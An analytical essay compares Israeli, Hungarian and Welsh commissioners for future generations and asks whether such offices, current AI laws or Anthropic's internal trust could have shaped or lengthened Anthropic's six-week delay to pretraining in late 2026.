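| Access to information | Documents from state bodies, with a security exemption | Any premises and any document | Information from a public body under review |
| Power to delay or halt | Could ask a committee for time to write an opinion | Could seek to suspend official decisions and, through a court, private activities | None |
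| Standing in court | None | Could sue, join other people's cases and apply to the Constitutional Court | None |
| Who appoints | The Speaker of parliament | Two-thirds of parliament, on the president's nomination | Welsh ministers |
| Who funds | Parliament | Parliament | Welsh ministers |
| Years of life | 2001 to 2006 | 2008 to 2011 | Since 2016 |
| Fate | Post left empty, law repealed in 2010 | Became a deputy in a shared office | Still open, with its law due for review |

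The two offices that could obstruct a government lost their post or their independence within about five years, while the Welsh office, which can only advise, is in its eleventh year. This could suggest that an office for future generations lasts only if it is weak.

The causes of the closures fit this conclusion less well than their dates do. Israeli legislators proposed to abolish the Commission before it had done much, and by the time they succeeded it had delayed nothing for four years. In Hungary, the same merger also made the commissioner for minorities a deputy, although Tóth Ambrusné writes that the commissioner for future generations had much stronger powers than the other ombudsmen. Both offices also ended after a change of government. The Welsh office first faced such a change in May 2026, because Labour had led every Welsh government until then. The table would look the same if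 new governments closed these offices whatever their powers.

Weak bodies that only gave advice have closed too. A survey of other countries by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations lists President Clinton's Council on Sustainable Development, which lasted from 1993 to 1999, and Britain's Sustainable Development Commission closed in 2011. Debisso and Szabó mention a 2013 UN report that picked out institutions in eight countries as pioneers. A fair test of whether power makes an office more likely to fall would need all eight, as well as the ones that failed. With only three cases, the weakest office would be the survivor one time in three even if power made no difference and two were bound to fall.

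Wales may soon provide better evidence on the theory that weak offices last. In October 2026, before an announcement on the M4 motorway, the Commissioner, Derek Walker, urged the new government not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). The previous government had refused a relief road there in 2019, but the office is advisory and could not make that refusal final. If the office can oppose ministers in public and remain intact after their review of its law, the theory will look stronger.

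### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and the security around its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The delay will last longer if the company is not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

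The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week pause would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated delay is much shorter than the pause because Anthropic paused one stage of its work and continued the rest of its research.

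Amodei also promised a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland's group expects that, if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period when AI improves fastest, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the low end of what Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by 126 days. None of these delays comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the risk. The delay estimates all come from one model, so they do not confirm one another.

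A three-day delay can still be worthwhile, depending on what people do with the six weeks. If superintelligence would end all deaths, its arriving three days later would mean at most 510,000 more deaths. For people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if the extra safety work lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 16,000. If a trillion future people also count, a reduction of one in two million is enough. The living and the unborn would disagree about this delay only if the reduction fell between those two numbers. Both groups should favor the delay if the work on security and alignment is any good.

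The estimate also suggests that the delay is a smaller sacrifice than Amodei implies. If Anthropic's progress slips by only three days, the company gives up about three days of its lead. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, listed on 19 November, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though one day's rise in a new stock may have had other causes.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He wants the car to stop. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. An office for future generations is one possible answer, so it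 matters how each of the three would have coped with the delay.

### Whether the offices could have done anything

None of the commissioners would have known of Anthropic's decision in time to affect it, because the company made it privately and published it afterwards. The Israeli and Welsh commissioners could demand documents only from public bodies. Hungary's commissioner could demand them from anyone, but he usually learned of a problem when somebody complained, and people outside a company can't complain about a training run they have never heard of.

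Anthropic had invited the outsiders who did know something. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. A few weeks before the delay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access.

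Authority is a harder problem, since no office in Jerusalem, Budapest or Cardiff can give orders to a company in San Francisco. Even if Anthropic had been a local firm, only Sándor Fülöp in Hungary could have written to it directly, using his power to call on anyone to stop harming the environment. Shoham, in Israel, advised parliament, which had no relevant bill before it, and the Welsh Act doesn't cover private companies.

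A training run harms the environment mainly through its use of electricity and water, which is not what worries Häggström. Fülöp interpreted his remit broadly. In the first report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary, his office claimed the right to investigate railway timetables because it regarded rail transport as directly connected with the right to a healthy environment. He might have claimed the right to investigate a data centre on the same reasoning, but the company would have fought him. Tóth Ambrusné reports that when he investigated a well-funded project, the developer or the local council usually questioned his authority.

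Wales shows how far an adviser can get by this route. Its office has issued a statement titled *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres in Wales*. Welsh ministers have power over planning, so they could act on the request, but the commissioner can't make them. Even a complete pause would only move the computers elsewhere, as most of the world's data centres are outside Wales.

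All three would have been too slow. Anthropic's delay was meant to last about six weeks. By the end of 2009, the Hungarian office had finished little more than a third of the investigations it had opened. The Welsh office completed two formal reviews in its first ten years, and its website now lists a third, Project Ynni (2026). Amodei makes a similar point about the slowness of legislatures in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

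They also lacked the expertise. Fülöp's staff of 35 had no known specialist in computing, while Anthropic moved about three times that many technical people to safety work for this one delay. The Welsh office lists AI and food as its two "critical focus" subjects in its annual report, but has about £1.6 million a year for all its work.

An office that failed on all these counts could still be useful in January, when Anthropic alone will decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training. A commissioner with no power except a public voice could ask the company to publish its standard before announcing that it has met it. The commissioners in Israel and Hungary got some of their best results by publishing information or a legal opinion that officials would have preferred to ignore.

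### Who can hold back a model now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share sale, so the publicity from a violation would matter to it much more than the fine.

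Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits begin only in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). These laws would make it easier to find out what a company is doing. They don't require a company to get permission to train a model, so none of them could have imposed or lengthened Anthropic's delay.

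The European Union's AI Act has more force. Companies that offer the most powerful general models in Europe must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a threshold of computing power. That could give officials warning before training ends. The Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But the Act applies to American companies through their business in the European market, and a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories in California may never enter that market.

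The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Amodei says the accord also encourages something close to embedded evaluators.

The US government may already have taken stronger action without a new law. The newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. If that is accurate, the government can act faster than any office in the table, at least against models already on sale.

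Amodei wants Congress to make such a power regular by letting the government block, through a defined procedure, both public releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees. He sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls, but he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval Amodei's further proposals that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued.

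The state laws, the EU AI Act and the accord take little account of future generations. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A disaster that killed everyone would qualify, but people not yet born would not count toward the threshold. A lock-in of power that injured nobody might not qualify. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider and includes harm to "society as a whole", which could cover future people, though the Act does not say so. Neither the state laws nor the AI Act appoints anyone to represent future generations, and the steps due under the accord concern safety teams, auditors and controls.

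### A trust inside the company

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, is the body with the best claim to represent the long term. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, a share designed to grow into a majority. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

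On paper, the trust does much better than any of the three public offices. Directors can find out about a training run before it starts, replace the chief executive, meet within a day, and consult the company's own researchers.

The trust's purpose is also broad enough to include people not yet born, but nothing obliges the trustees to consider them separately. Under the 2023 arrangement, trustees choose their successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Nobody outside can appeal against the trustees' actions. ABC News' account of the delay does not mention the trust, so there is no public sign of whether the trust requested, approved or merely heard about the delay.

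OpenAI has a comparable body, a safety committee that can halt the release of a model under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in 2025. A company can therefore give somebody the power to halt a release, but it is unclear whether that power would survive a serious conflict with shareholders, because no such conflict has become public.

### What an effective office would need

To have real influence over frontier AI, the office would have to be in a country that can compel the companies, which mostly means the United States, or in a market they need. It would need the right to see a company's risk assessments before training begins, as embedded evaluators may soon do, and a duty to keep technical secrets. It would also need a few specialists who can understand the assessments. Because such specialists are scarce and expensive, the office should borrow them from a safety regulator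 or testing institute instead of building its own laboratory.

The hardest choice is whether the office should be able to delay decisions. Tremmel (2021), in *Four Branches Model of Government*, argues that offices for future generations should be able to propose laws but not delay or prevent them, because that keeps the offices democratically legitimate. This suits a decision like the security charter, which a parliament debates and votes on, but not a training run, which may finish before a committee can schedule a hearing.

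As a compromise, the office could ask a regulator or court for a short suspension, say thirty days, when a company is about to take a step that future generations could not undo. Hungary's law worked this way for environmental damage. Tremmel's worry about legitimacy would carry less weight, because a body answerable to the public would make the decision.

The office would also need a test it could apply without settling how dangerous AI is, since no law sets the kind of measurable limit that Fülöp relied on for noise. Another rule he used would transfer more easily. Hungary's Constitutional Court had held that the state may not let the environment deteriorate or allow "the risk of deterioration", and his office took this to forbid any lowering of the existing level of protection. Applied to AI, the rule would forbid a company to train or release a stronger model with weaker safeguards than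 the last one had. An official could check this by comparing the documents that describe each model's safeguards, without estimating the chance of catastrophe.

The rule has a gap, since safeguards that were good enough for one model may be far too weak for the next. It would also need to cover a question that a safety regulator might not ask, which is whether people in fifty years could reverse the decision if they disliked it. An official who asked the founders of the security charter that question would have found that nobody was training human police.

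Independence depends on details such as how vacancies are handled and how the budget is set. Israel's Commission ended in practice when nobody filled the vacant post, while in Hungary Gyula Bándi was still at work almost three years after his term should have expired. An office whose head stays until a successor takes over can't be closed by a failure to appoint one. A budget fixed for the whole term would help for the same reason.

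Britain has come closest to proposing a national version. *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations*, a working paper that looked at Finland, Hungary and Wales, recommends a House of Lords committee for future generations, a reformed National Infrastructure Commission and a UK commissioner. Lord Bird's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, modelled on the Welsh Act, would have created a UK commissioner and a joint committee of both Houses of Parliament. A 2020 version would also have required companies to consider how their activities affect the country's wellbeing.

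That last clause matters most for AI, because the Welsh Act leaves private companies out. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British commissioner could at least write to one frontier developer in its own country. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, could supply the expertise. But Parliament never passed the 2020 bill, and a duty to "consider" is weak. Welsh councils and health boards have had a stronger duty for ten years, and some gave it little or no thought.

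### The case against

An office that depends on companies for information can end up seeing the problem as they do. Interest groups would also have reason to try to capture it, because they could claim to speak for future people, who cannot contradict them. An industry lobbyist could tell the commissioner that future people need cures and wealth soon, or that they would suffer if China built superintelligence first. A campaigner for a permanent ban could tell her that future people need no AI at all.

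The foreword to the Welsh office's latest annual report is a mild example of the temptation. Its narrator is "Ameerah", a fictional ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050, who thanks the people of the 2020s for their bold decisions. The device is harmless and probably makes a dry document more readable. But Ameerah can only be grateful for what the office recommends, and a real ten-year-old in 2050 might have preferred something else, such as a motorway.

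A more serious objection is that the office would duplicate a regulator's work. Anthropic's delay was good for both living people and those not yet born on any plausible estimate of what the safety work achieves, so a regulator that considered only the living would have approved it. Such a regulator would also support most of what Amodei wants in law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Money spent on a commissioner could instead fund testers, and lawmakers could add a sentence to the regulator's duties requiring it to consider people not yet born.

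The Welsh experience is a reason to doubt that a single sentence in a safety regulator's mandate would be enough, since a body with urgent work tends to put a vague duty last, and a safety regulator would have urgent work every day. It makes more sense to appoint one named person inside the regulator to ask about reversibility and long-term effects, with the right to publish her advice when her colleagues reject it. This would cost a few salaries, which is less than a new institution would cost, although a hostile government could remove her as easily as Hungary's parliament demoted Fülöp.

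The last objection is that strict rules would move development abroad. Frontier companies could withhold their best models from a small country, or train them somewhere else. Rivals could catch up with a company that waited. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, and a power to impose long delays would be of little use once that lead was gone. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead. If he is right, even an American office with every power described here could secure only a small part of the delay it ought to ask for.

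He concludes that the United States should pause and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Many people in the industry want at least the means to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Governments would take years to negotiate a slowdown, and the agreement might set limits that last for decades. A commissioner for future generations would have time to contribute, and a reason to insist on a date when later governments could change the terms.
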